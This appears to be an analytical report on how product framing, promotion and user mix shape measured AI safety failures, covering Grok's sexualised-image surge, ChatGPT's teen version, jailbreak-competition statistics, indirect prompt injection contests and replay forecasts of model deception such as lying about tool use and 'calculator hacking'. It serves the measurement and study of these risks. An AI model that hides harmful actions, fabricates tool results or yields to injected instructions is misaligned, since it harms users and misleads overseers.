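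AI Forensics may already have the data to tell these apart. Its sample covers the six days before Musk's picture and the two days starting with it, but the published 53% combines both periods. At the average daily volumes in the New York Times data, the last two days would account for about 80% of all images from those eight days, so the 53% may mostly describe the surge. Splitting the sample at 31 December would give at least a rough baseline.

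### What started the surge

Deployment framing includes advertising as well as labels, so whether it caused the surge depends partly on which is meant. The "spicy" label is a weak candidate because it had already existed for almost five months, in a product that people didn't need to open to make these requests. It might have given Grok a reputation for permissiveness that spread to X, but abuse of the X account apparently dates back to the summer the label was introduced.

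Musk's promotion fits the timing better. By sharing a picture, the platform's owner showed a very large audience that the tool existed and what to ask for, and implied that nobody would mind. If this explanation is right, the promotion would have brought in new users and changed what existing ones requested. Musk kept promoting Grok as the images spread, and Indicator counted at least 30 celebratory posts or reshares on 7 and 8 January. These came too late to have started the spread, but they may have sustained it.

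The editing feature arrived at almost the same time as Musk's picture, and the number of images may have been rising before he posted it. CCDH's total starts two days earlier than the New York Times total and is about 200,000 images larger. If both are right, Grok posted about 100,000 images a day on 29 and 30 December, three times the average for the nine days before the surge. That would suggest that the increase came from the feature, or from a trend that Musk noticed and joined. This is only suggestive, because both totals are rounded and the organisations may have counted images differently. X could investigate this much better, because it knows which users saw Musk's post and when each of them first had the editing button.

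Editing on X was also unusually easy. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, note that making such images used to require a tool, a photograph of the target, a private place to generate the result and somewhere to publish it. On X, a single reply replaced all four. But people were already misusing the account in the summer, so the December feature may have made editing easier or more prominent rather than newly possible.

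Public replies probably made the surge grow faster once it had begun. In Bouchaud's data, 95.3% of mentions of Grok were replies, and 97.5% of those were under somebody else's post, where everyone reading the thread could see which requests had worked. *Follow-Up*, by Copyleaks, which sells AI-detection software, describes later users escalating earlier users' requests, and the Guardian's report describes people coaching one another. Neither measured how many requests were imitations. If many were, a weak initial cause could have produced a very large surge, and its size would be poor evidence of how strong that cause was.

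Grok's weak filters let these requests produce images. AI Forensics found that simple requests worked, so people didn't need to get around any safeguards. As evidence that filters matter, CIR points to ChatGPT and Google's Nano Banana image tool, which restrict such content and had seen far less visible abuse. The comparison is reasonable but imperfect, because those tools give their results in private, where abuse would be less visible anyway. Weak filters alone also can't explain the timing, unless xAI loosened them in late December.

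Most likely, weak filters and easy editing made the abuse possible, and promotion and imitation determined when it took off and how far it went. If so, framing helped cause the abuse, but more through Musk's posts than through a mode label.

The case also concerns harmful requests more than adversarial probing, because people rarely had to try to get around safeguards. Trying a few such requests before release would have exposed the weakness, even without a forecast of how many people would make them. EU law already required X to assess these risks. A forecast would have been more useful for judging the scale of the harm.

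### After the restrictions

The payment rule changed who could make images. AI Forensics found that verified users, who are mostly paying subscribers, accounted for 22% of image generations before the rule and almost all afterwards. Conger and colleagues report that the number of images fell significantly.

The share of images showing people in minimal attire also fell, from about half to under 10% by 13 or 14 January, around or slightly before the day X announced its technical block. AI Forensics takes this as a sign of new safeguards, but a change in who could use the tool could in principle produce the same fall. If 10% of verified users' images and 65% of unverified users' images had always shown people in minimal attire, the overall share would have started at 53% and dropped to 10% as soon as unverified users lost access. It seems unlikely that the two groups differed so much, but AI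 Forensics could check by comparing them in its December sample.

Grok's outputs can't show whether people stopped making these requests. Conger and colleagues say that Grok largely ignored one common type of request after the second restriction, so some people were still making it. All the request counts come from the surge or just before it.

Fontana and colleagues studied the period after both restrictions, from 19 February to 27 March. They collected about 2 million public conversations with Grok and analysed the 50,041 in which Grok had made an image that they could still retrieve. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these, and a human reviewer confirmed that in 1,526, or 3.05% of those analysed, someone asked for a sexualised image of a real person and got one. Leaving out 57 requests in which users presented themselves as the person in the picture lowers this to 2.94%.

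The 65% found before the restrictions and the 3% found after them can't be compared directly, because the earlier studies counted anything that looked sexualised, whereas Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests involving a real person. They have no comparable data from before the restrictions and say they can't tell whether the rate went up or down. Their collection could still help fill the gap in request data, because the conversations without images should include requests that Grok refused.

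They also found that a few people made a large share of the abusive requests. The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, and 170 of these accounted for 56.2% of cases. The nine most active accounted for 20.3%, and removing them would lower the rate from 3.05% to about 2.4%. During the surge, by contrast, AI Forensics' 20,000 images came from 8,500 people. This is roughly what one would expect if promotion drew a large, casual crowd and the restrictions left behind a smaller, more determined group, though the samples aren't comparable enough to prove it.

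### ChatGPT's adult mode

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a plan to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT in a separate mode. OpenAI delayed the mode twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The company said it first wanted to study the effects of sexual chats and emotional attachment, as Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reports. In September 2026, the mode still had no launch date and the usual restrictions still applied, according to the Brazilian newspaper Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

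The adult mode never launched, so it provides no evidence about requests, but it illustrates how adding a mode can change failure rates. An erotic request that breaks the rules in ordinary ChatGPT would be allowed in the adult mode. If the people making such requests switched modes, ChatGPT's overall failure rate would fall even though the requests were the same and the model was no better at refusing.

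Most adults who wanted erotic conversation would have left the standard version for the adult mode, so a larger share of the erotic requests remaining in the standard version would come from minors, for whom a wrong answer is more serious. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that OpenAI's age check mistook minors for adults in about 12% of cases, and that ChatGPT had 100 million under-age users a week. If that error rate applied to all of them, the check would classify about 12 million minors as adults. The rate might well be higher among minors who wanted to use the adult mode, because they would have a reason to seem older.

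### Moving teenagers into their own version

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026, with tighter limits on romantic and sexual chat and on content about suicide and self-harm, according to ABC News' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (2026). The teen version also avoids implying that it has feelings for the user, and it guides students through homework instead of just giving answers.

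Sorting people this way changes the measured failure rate of both versions, even if everyone keeps asking the same things and the model gives the same answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that adults send 900,000 requests and teenagers send 100,000. Responses to adults fail 10 times per 100,000, and responses to teenagers fail 50 times per 100,000 because more answers are inappropriate for teenagers. The realistic case in the table below assumes that the sorter misses 12% of teenagers' requests and wrongly moves 5% of adults' requests to the teen version.

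| Situation | Requests | Failures | Failures per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One product for everyone | 1,000,000 | 140 | 14 |
| Perfect sorting, standard version | 900,000 | 90 | 10 |
| Perfect sorting, teen version | 100,000 | 50 | 50 |
| Realistic sorting, standard version | 867,000 | about 92 | 10.6 |
| Realistic sorting, teen version | 133,000 | about 48 | 36.5 |

The standard version appears to become safer in both cases, although total failures stay at 140. With realistic sorting, the teen version also looks safer than it is for teenagers, because a third of its requests come from adults. If the sorter mistook more adults for teenagers, the teen version would look even safer.

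In practice the stricter rules and safeguards change $f$ as well, and being in the teen version could change what people ask. An adult wrongly placed in it may start testing its limits out of irritation. A 17-year-old may dislike the teen version's name and give a false age.

Requests to the two versions are also hard to compare because OpenAI estimates age partly from the types of questions people ask. If homework questions make someone look young, the teen version will receive more of them partly because OpenAI places the people who ask them there. A difference between the versions would then reflect this sorting as much as the label. Comparing people who stated their ages would avoid this, though some of them will have lied.

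### Under-18 test results

OpenAI published its first dedicated under-18 tests on 6 August 2026, twelve days before the teen version opened. They use some of the hardest examples from real traffic, including adversarial ones, and measure how well responses meet its standards for teenagers. OpenAI compared the August versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna with an older model:

| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
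|---|---|---|---|
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous activities | 72.5% | 86.5% | 85.7% |
| Sexual content | 96.2% | 97.1% | 98.4% |
| Eating disorders | 63.5% | 80.8% | 81.0% |
| Emotional reliance | 93.7% | 92.1% | 92.7% |
| Self-harm | 97.7% | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| Gore | 83.2% | 87.2% | 86.7% |

The largest improvement is on eating disorders, where Sol's failures fell from about 36% of responses to 19%. But OpenAI says it observed no statistically significant differences from the GPT-5.5 models. An ordinary test at the usual 5% threshold would miss a gap that large only if there were fewer than about 50 responses from each model. Either the under-18 set is very small, or OpenAI's statement doesn't apply to every category.

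According to OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, the model applies age-appropriate limits more consistently than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. This is again a comparison between models on difficult cases that OpenAI chose.

A separate test in the August card shows how far results on difficult cases can differ from typical use. When a simulated user pressed the models on self-harm over a long conversation, 9.9% of Sol's messages broke the policy, compared with 3.3% for the June model. OpenAI saw no such increase when it tried the new model with real users, though those users were of all ages and the company was still investigating the discrepancy.

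The under-18 prompts also predate ChatGPT for Teens. They can show how a model handles difficult requests OpenAI already knew about, but not whether the new name and homework features attract different teenagers or change what teenagers ask.

In October, Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens, found failures in five key areas and called it an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's results, because Common Sense Media was looking for failures in a finished product, while OpenAI was comparing models on its own set of difficult cases.

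## How often people attack a model, and whether its presentation matters

The worked example of a relaunched chatbot assumed that 0.5% of requests were probes and that 2% of those succeeded. Real figures are hard to find, and many published attack figures measure something slightly different. A high figure can mean that many users probe, that a few users make many attempts, or that a large share of attempts succeed.

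Call the share of users who probe $s$, the average number of attempts each of them makes $a$, and the share of attempts that succeed $q$. Among $N$ users, the expected number of successful attacks is

$$N \times s \times a \times q$$

Suppose two products each have users who send an average of 100 requests a month. In the first, 1% of users probe the model, making 50 attempts each. In the second, half of users make one attempt each. Probes are 0.5% of requests in both, so with the same $q$ the products have the same failure rate. But the first company could end most of its probing by suspending 1% of its accounts, while the second would have to suspend half of its customers, most of them merely curious. Presentation could also change $s$ without changing $a$, for example if an advertisement brings in more people who try once and lose interest.

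The chance that a person eventually succeeds depends on both $a$ and $q$. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once ($1 - 0.99^{100}$).

Even $q$ is hard to measure reliably, because it depends on what counts as a success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight types of attack on three open-weight models. One type succeeded 96.0% of the time when a program checked the responses for keywords, but 2.7% of the time when a language model judged them. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two other types.

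### Estimates from ordinary use

The most direct estimate of $s$ comes from a June and July 2024 survey of 906 UK adults who used chatbots at least once a week, reported in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025). About 28% said they had tried to get a chatbot to produce something it had at first refused, roughly half of them once and half several times.

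The 28% is a generous count of adversarial probing because it includes people who, like one respondent, reworded a harmless request after the chatbot misunderstood it. Entertainment, testing the chatbot's limits and wanting specific information were about equally common motives. The question also covered a person's whole history with any chatbot, so the 28% can't be converted into a share of one product's monthly users or of its requests.

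The 28% figure also depends on how often chatbots refuse. Grosse and Ebert asked only the 351 respondents who had ever met a refusal whether they had tried to get around it, and 231 of them, about two thirds, had. If a company halved the share of users who ever met a refusal, and two thirds of those users still tried to get around it, the figure would fall to 14% even though users were no less inclined to try.

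The survey gives a rough idea of how much user selection could matter. About 32% of the men and 16% of the women had tried to get around a refusal, although in a regression neither gender nor any other characteristic reliably predicted who had tried. If an advertising campaign raised the share of men among a product's users from 50% to 80%, and nothing else changed, the share of users who had tried would rise only from about 24% to 29%. A campaign that selected people for their interest in breaking things could have a much larger effect, but the survey didn't measure that interest.

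Chat logs avoid the problem of self-reporting, but it is hard to tell which messages in them are probes. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) combined 2.2 million conversations from six public collections, including WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. An automatic classifier rated the user's side as toxic in about 5% of them. In a third of those, it also rated the model's side as toxic, and the researchers counted these as successful jailbreaks.

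The researchers deliberately ignored what users intended, because intent is rarely clear from logs. Their 5% is therefore no better a measure of harmful requests than the toxicity flags in ShareChat. It is also a share of conversations, which can't be converted into a share of users. About 78,000 conversations in the pool come from red-teaming events at DEF CON, a hacker conference, and the purpose of those events was to attack the model.

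The trend in toxicity over time is more useful than its level. In WildChat, the models' replies became less toxic in June 2023, which Creo and colleagues attribute to updates by OpenAI, while users' messages stayed about as toxic as before. The stricter model doesn't seem to have driven away the people who wrote toxic messages or provoked more such messages. But the data are observational, and the classifier would probably miss a user who responded to the stricter model by disguising a request in polite language.

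Other sources show what probing looks like but not how common it is. *RICoTA* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) collects conversations that users of a human-like Korean social chatbot had posted on a forum. The users were testing the chatbot, trying to "tame" it, or starting sexual conversations. A persona may therefore attract tests that an evaluator wouldn't think of for a plain assistant. People presumably posted the conversations they found most entertaining, so the collection can't be used to estimate how often users do these things.

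Providers have much better data but publish little of it. When Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Anthropic reported that the model's safety classifiers were triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. These classifiers respond to topics, including most questions about biology and chemistry, and Anthropic tuned them to catch many harmless requests. The figure would therefore include people who weren't probing the model, such as chemistry students. No large provider appears to publish the share of its users who probe its models or how many attempts they make. The survey's division into "once" and "several times" is the closest thing to a published figure for attempts per person in ordinary use.

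### What paid attackers can show

Red-team events produce far more data on attacks than ordinary logs do. But their participants have signed up to attack, so $s$ is close to 100% by design, and $a$ depends mostly on the prizes.

Gray Swan, an AI security company, has run two of the largest such competitions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long event in March and April 2025, in which people tried to make AI agents break their rules across 22 models and 44 scenarios. Participants won prizes for the number of successful attacks, for speed, and for being the first to break a model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the more recent competition, which lasted three weeks and covered 13 models. Participants hid instructions in material that an agent reads while it works, such as an email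 or a web page, and had to make the agent do something harmful without its reply revealing what it had done.

| | 2025 event | Later event |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Attempts per participant | about 900 | about 585 |
| Successes | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | about 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

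A typical user can't be expected to make 900 attempts in a month. Prizes that reward the number of successes give people a reason to keep going after the first. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes an eight-day event with a similar average, in which 339 researchers held over 300,000 chats and four teams shared $55,000.

Publicity also affects how often people attack a model. *APort Vault* (2026) analyses a contest in which people tried to persuade a payment agent to send money to recipients its policy didn't allow. The contest ran from March to August 2026, but 97.7% of its 4,371 attacks arrived in the first week, at about 600 a day. After that there were fewer than one a day, even though nobody ever won the top prize of $5,000. An evaluator who assumed the launch week was typical would have overestimated the rate of later attacks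 several hundredfold.

Success rates apply to ordinary products better than attempt counts do, but only if readers know how the rates are defined. In the later Gray Swan competition, participants could try an attack and see the result before submitting it for judging. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of those submitted. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports an average success rate of 12.7%, nearly four times the 3.4% in the table, because it divides by user sessions instead of attempts.

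An average success rate also doesn't show which scenarios the successes came from. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, with about 0.5% of 12,000 attempts succeeding. If those roughly 60 successes had been spread at random across the 37 scored scenarios, about seven scenarios would have had none, but 24 had none. Some scenarios probably received fewer attempts than others, but it seems likely that the model was very resistant in most situations and noticeably weaker in a few. Identifying those few is more useful to a company about to release a product than knowing the average rate.

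The kinds of failure may generalize better than the other results. Attacks succeeded more often against agents that used tools such as email or shopping services (4.82%) than against coding agents (2.51%). Attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on every other model 44% to 81% of the time, while those that succeeded against the weaker models seldom worked on the strongest. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds through August 2026. If the scenarios stay similar, repeated rounds could show whether particular weaknesses are disappearing.

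Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading their rates as real-world attack frequencies. Participants could see the conversation they were attacking and knew exactly which action to aim for, but real attackers usually lack this information. Participants also had only one turn, so an attacker with more turns might succeed more often than the rates suggest. The attack arrives in an email or a web page, so the attacker need not be a user of the product. A label on the product's menu can affect such an attacker only by making the product look like a more or less attractive target.

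To stop participants favouring particular models, Gray Swan also hid the models' names and listed them in a different random order for each person. Most models then attracted between 130 and 160 attackers. Both measures are good practice for comparing models, but they mean the data can't show whether a famous name or a reputation for safety draws more attacks. Gray Swan could find out by showing the real names to a random half of the participants in a future round. Prizes for each success would encourage people to attack the models they expected to be weak, so a flat reward for taking part would make the test fairer.

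A large number of attempts can also make a failed attack campaign look like stronger evidence of safety than it is. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred probes, each shaped by the last reply, has run one trial, not a hundred. The strength of the evidence from a failed campaign then depends on how often the same procedure would succeed against an unsafe model and how often it would succeed against an acceptable one. If it succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, a failure multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by (1 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.9), or nine. If it succeeds against 90% and 85%, the factor is only 1.5. Both procedures have the same success rate against unsafe models, so a reader can't judge the significance of a failure from that rate alone.

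A universal jailbreak is one that works on a wide range of forbidden requests. According to the think tank CNAS (2026), Anthropic's defences had by January 2026 withstood 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours, or almost two a minute, without a universal jailbreak. By Kaur's reasoning, the number of separate campaigns would be more informative than the number of attempts or hours.

### Dares and permissive labels

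A company that advertises its model as very secure may attract people who want to prove it wrong. Breaking a system with a reputation for strength is more impressive than breaking one known to be weak, and journalists are more likely to write about it. On this view, a claim of strong security raises both $s$ and $a$. The claim might also discourage people who want forbidden content from any source, because they can go to an easier product. It could therefore bring more attempts, but from people with less harmful aims.

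An assistant with a permissive label, such as "unfiltered", may instead receive more harmful requests but fewer attempts to trick it. People disguise requests because they expect a refusal, so someone who expects the model to comply has no reason to disguise anything.

This matters because a company may monitor attacks with a detector that looks for adversarial wording. In an invented example where the model and the policy stay the same, the model fails on 10% of harmful requests that people make plainly and 20% of those they disguise.

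| Per 100,000 requests | Neutral label | Permissive label |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests made plainly | 300 | 960 |
| Harmful requests in disguise | 100 | 40 |
| Requests the detector flags | 100 | 40 |
| Failures | 50 | 104 |

The detector shows a 60% fall in attacks while the number of failures doubles. In this example, it flags every disguised request and nothing else, so the company's only mistake is treating disguise as a measure of harm. A classifier based on what people asked for, however they worded it, would show harmful requests rising from 400 to 1,000.

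Some indirect evidence supports this. In Grosse and Ebert's survey, people tried to get around refusals they had met, so a product that seldom refuses gives them fewer refusals to get around. During the surge of sexualised images on X, simple requests were often enough to get such images from Grok, and a detector designed to catch tricks would have missed those requests.

Creo and colleagues found that conversations they classed as jailbreaks were hardly more complex than normal ones on several measures, including vocabulary and predictability. They suggest that human ingenuity limits how sophisticated attacks become. But their definition of a jailbreak depends on toxicity, so many of these conversations may contain no attempt to trick the model. The finding would then mean that people mostly write toxic messages plainly. Either way, a detector that relied on unusual complexity would probably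 miss most of these conversations.

The prediction could be wrong for at least two reasons. Even a permissive product has limits, and people who enjoy finding limits may look for the new ones. Users who expect a permissive system may also retry more persistently when it refuses, a possibility that the overselling experiment raised. Separately, if the company loosens its policy when it changes the label, the official number of failures could fall for that reason alone, as in the example of ChatGPT's adult mode.

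### Oracle's "Unbreakable" campaign

The best-known test of the idea that boasting invites attacks comes from conventional software. In late 2001 the database company Oracle began advertising its products as "unbreakable". The Irish Times' *Oracle's 'unbreakable' boast attracting hackers* reports that attacks on Oracle's website rose from the normal 3,000 a week to 30,000 during the campaign's first seven weeks, according to Mark Jarvis, the company's chief marketing officer.

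Two years later, Oracle's chief security officer, Mary Ann Davidson, gave a slightly different account. Chapman's *Oracle unshakeable on unbreakable promise* reports her as saying that port scans of Oracle's network rose from 2,000 a week to 30,000. A port scan checks which services on a computer accept connections. It can come before an attack, but it doesn't break into anything.

Jarvis and Davidson both give a final figure of 30,000, but one account has a tenfold rise and the other a fifteenfold rise. They may have been describing the same data, with one of them misremembering the starting point. If so, Jarvis's "attacks" were mostly scans. Or they may have been describing two different measurements that happened to end at the same round number. Neither article explains how Oracle counted.

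Both figures come from Oracle. Jarvis ran its advertising and had a reason to exaggerate, because tens of thousands of failed attacks would help sell a product called unbreakable. Davidson had less reason to exaggerate and said openly that the company had been "flinging down the gauntlet", but she was speaking at an Oracle conference, which Chapman attended as the company's guest. Oracle may also have started watching its network more closely after making such a boast, and would then have detected more scans even if the real number had stayed the same.

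Jarvis said that many of the attackers tried to exploit holes in Windows NT, a Microsoft operating system that the targeted servers didn't use. Someone who had taken up Oracle's dare would more likely have looked for holes in Oracle's software. This suggests that the Windows NT attacks came from programs that try the same attack on every address they find. Two worms that spread this way through Microsoft's web server software, Code Red and Nimda, had appeared a few months before the campaign.

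The campaign may still have had an effect. Amateurs who had seen the advertisements could have pointed ready-made tools at Oracle's site without checking what it ran. Since both worms were already circulating, Oracle's "normal" 3,000 may have included some of their traffic. Separating the campaign's effect from background traffic would require counts from similar companies for the same weeks, and neither Jarvis nor Davidson offered any.

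The figures also count attempts, not people. An extra 27,000 scans a week is about 160 an hour, which one person with a script could easily produce. So even if the campaign caused the whole increase, it might have drawn anywhere from one new attacker to thousands.

Oracle said none of the attempts had succeeded, but they targeted its website, so their failure shows little about its database. CRN's *Breaking the Unbreakable?* reports that Giga Information Group, a research firm, had meanwhile identified three vulnerabilities in the database. The most damaging response to Oracle's boast may have come from a few analysts, whose work would hardly have changed a count of weekly attacks.

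Oracle's security chief believed the campaign had made the company a target, and she was in a good position to judge. Her view makes the prediction more plausible, but the size of the increase is almost useless for forecasting. The Oracle case is also evidence about AI only by analogy. Scanning a network takes a script, while probing a chatbot takes no technical skill, so a dare aimed at chatbot users could reach far more people able to accept it.

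### The launch of Claude Fable 5

The nearest recent equivalent in AI is the launch of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic described the model as safe for general use and said that an outside bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. But the announcement also said that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible, and that Anthropic expected adversaries to look for them.

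ZeroFox's *Flash Report* describes a post about Fable 5 on a dark web forum the day after the model's launch. On 12 June, the US government restricted foreign nationals' access to the model, and Anthropic withdrew it for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards. Anthropic called the reported bypass narrow in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, and later said that weaker models could find the same software vulnerabilities. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with an additional classifier.

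This fits the prediction that claims of strength attract attacks, but it would probably have happened without any such claim. Fable 5 was unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities, so criminals had reason to want it and security researchers had reason to test it. New models also attract attention because they are new, as the payment contest did in its first week. ZeroFox, which sells threat intelligence, says it continuously sees discussion of jailbreaks for many AI tools, including older Claude models. The forum posts don't show an increase without a count from before the launch, or for a comparable model with quieter marketing.

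The Amazon report is also a poor measure of how often the public probes a model. It came from professionals at a company that works with Anthropic on security, and one report of success doesn't show how many people tried and failed.

Anthropic has since proposed a five-level scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks. It scores each jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. The scale measures what a successful jailbreak makes possible, not how many people attempt one. Outsiders could begin to estimate $s$ and $a$ as well if they had counts of detected attempts and of the accounts behind them.

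Such counts would need careful interpretation, because Anthropic now also invites researchers to submit potential jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne. The invitation is meant to increase probing and probably will. If attempts rise after the next launch, Anthropic will need to separate attempts by people it invited from attempts by people who came because of what it said about the model.

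## Testing on replayed conversations, and where that stops working

A company that can't predict how people will probe a new model can reuse the requests they sent to the old one. Deployment simulation, the method that produced OpenAI's harassment estimate for GPT-5.5, does this. In their June 2026 test of the method, Williams and colleagues compared its forecasts with what new ChatGPT models did after release. They also measured how much of the error arose because users' conversations had changed. Their test is therefore the most direct evidence on how much a real product's mix of requests changes between models.

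### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with a released model, and keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the new responses automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Grade every response against a fixed description of each known misbehaviour. The share that matches is the forecast.
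5. After the release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

Williams and colleagues write 5.4→5.2 for GPT-5.4 responding to the openings of conversations that people had with GPT-5.2. This puts the new model's $f$ and the old model's $p$ into the formula for the failure rate. Each replay stops after one response. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

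The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, which reason before they answer. For GPT-5.4, a grading model checked for 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or unsafe advice on self-harm, and most of the others were deception, such as inventing the result of a web search.

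The GPT-5.4 forecasts are the most convincing because the researchers registered them publicly before looking at the real rates. They registered a first set on 6 March 2026, improved the simulator after the model's release, and registered a second set on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team saw the outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective.

The search for new misbehaviour has had one success so far. GPT-5.1 showed a new behaviour called "calculator hacking", using its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues found that replaying older conversations would have revealed this before release, but they ran that check after release, when they already knew about it.

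### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's system cards test each model on challenging prompts, so the researchers compared how well those prompts and replayed conversations predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Across three launches, the nine disallowed-content categories with results from both methods had 13 changes of at least 1.5-fold. Replay got the direction right for 12 of them (92%) and the challenging prompts for 7 (54%).

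Replay's lead over the challenging prompts depends heavily on extremism. No model failed any of the challenging prompts in that category, so they predicted no change at all three launches, even though extremist responses became more or less common each time. That is a real weakness in the prompts, but without extremism, replay gets 9 of 10 changes right and the prompts get 7. Only four of the 13 changes belong to GPT-5.4, the one launch with blind forecasts. Replay got all four right and the prompts got two.

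Replay also forecasts the rates themselves. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error was 1.5-fold, which would mean forecasting 15 or about 7 cases per 100,000 when the true number is 10. Some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts were much further off:

| Behaviour, per 100,000 responses | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.2 |
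|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 | 56.0 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 39.0 | 17.9 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 10.6 | 32.1 | 12.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |

Replay worked best for lying about tools. The rate tripled, and replay predicted this almost exactly from conversations people had with the older model, so the increase probably came from the model rather than from a change in what people asked. Replay did worst on calculator hacking, where its prediction was off by a factor of 21. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have been off by a factor of about three.

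Replay came closer than assuming no change in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and the registered test showed no evidence of an overall advantage (p = 0.66). Williams and colleagues note that replay came closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold. Part of that result comes from how those categories were selected, since assuming no change is wrong by at least 1.5-fold in every one of them. Evaluators also don't know before a release which categories will change that much.

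The registered result isn't strong evidence against replay either. The scoring rule gives common behaviours the most weight, so a few categories determine the average. Replay would have come out ahead if just one category, fabricated facts, had been left out.

The total may matter more than the individual categories to a company planning its review team. Across the 11 kinds of disallowed content, the forecast was about 222 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual total was 312. The forecast was too low in eight categories, too high in two and exact in one. Assuming no change would have given 242, also too low but slightly closer.

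### Separating changed conversations from a faulty simulator

A forecast can be wrong because people talk to GPT-5.4 differently from how they talked to GPT-5.2, or because the simulator doesn't reproduce the conditions in which ChatGPT runs, such as how its web browser behaves. To distinguish these causes, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 was in use and then replayed its own conversations to it, a run they call 5.4→5.4.

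The original forecast (5.4→5.2) and this second replay (5.4→5.4) use the same model and the same simulator, so any difference between them comes from the conversations. The second replay and the real product have the same model and the same conversations, so any difference between those two comes from the simulator. Writing $f$ for GPT-5.4's chance of failure in the real product and $\tilde f$ for its chance of failure in the simulator, the whole error is the product of two ratios:

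$$\frac{\text{actual rate}}{\text{forecast}} = \underbrace{\frac{\sum_x p_{5.4}(x)\, f(x)}{\sum_x p_{5.4}(x)\, \tilde f(x)}}_{\text{simulator}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\sum_x p_{5.4}(x)\, \tilde f(x)}{\sum_x p_{5.2}(x)\, \tilde f(x)}}_{\text{changed conversations}}$$

The two errors can partly cancel. If the simulator halves the rate of some behaviour and the older conversations double it, the forecast will be right by luck, so the total error alone can't show how much the conversations changed.

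With a perfect simulator, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. Changed conversations could therefore explain at most a factor of 2.5 in the 21-fold error for calculator hacking, and the simulator must account for a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated responses through different software from ChatGPT's. They say they have since fixed this.

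The 2.5-fold limit is less surprising given how failure rates depend on the mix of requests. If a behaviour occurs only in one kind of conversation, and the model's chance of failing in such a conversation stays the same, the overall failure rate changes in proportion to that kind's share of the traffic. A common kind of conversation can't grow much, since one that already makes up half of the traffic can at most double. Many of the deceptive behaviours can arise in ordinary questions and errands, so a large shift in their rates was unlikely.

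Rare kinds of conversation can grow by a much larger factor than common ones. In the invented chatbot relaunch, for example, probing rose from 0.5% to 3% of requests. The result is therefore more informative for rare categories, such as extremism and sexual content involving minors, where the limit also held. ChatGPT's users evidently didn't start seeking these things much more or less often when GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-5.2. This is the best available evidence that a change in requests can be small.

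The comparison between the two sets of conversations is observational and covers only one change of model. The openings also contain earlier replies from whichever model was in use, so the 2.5-fold figure combines changes in what users wrote with changes in the replies they were responding to. These changes could have offset each other.

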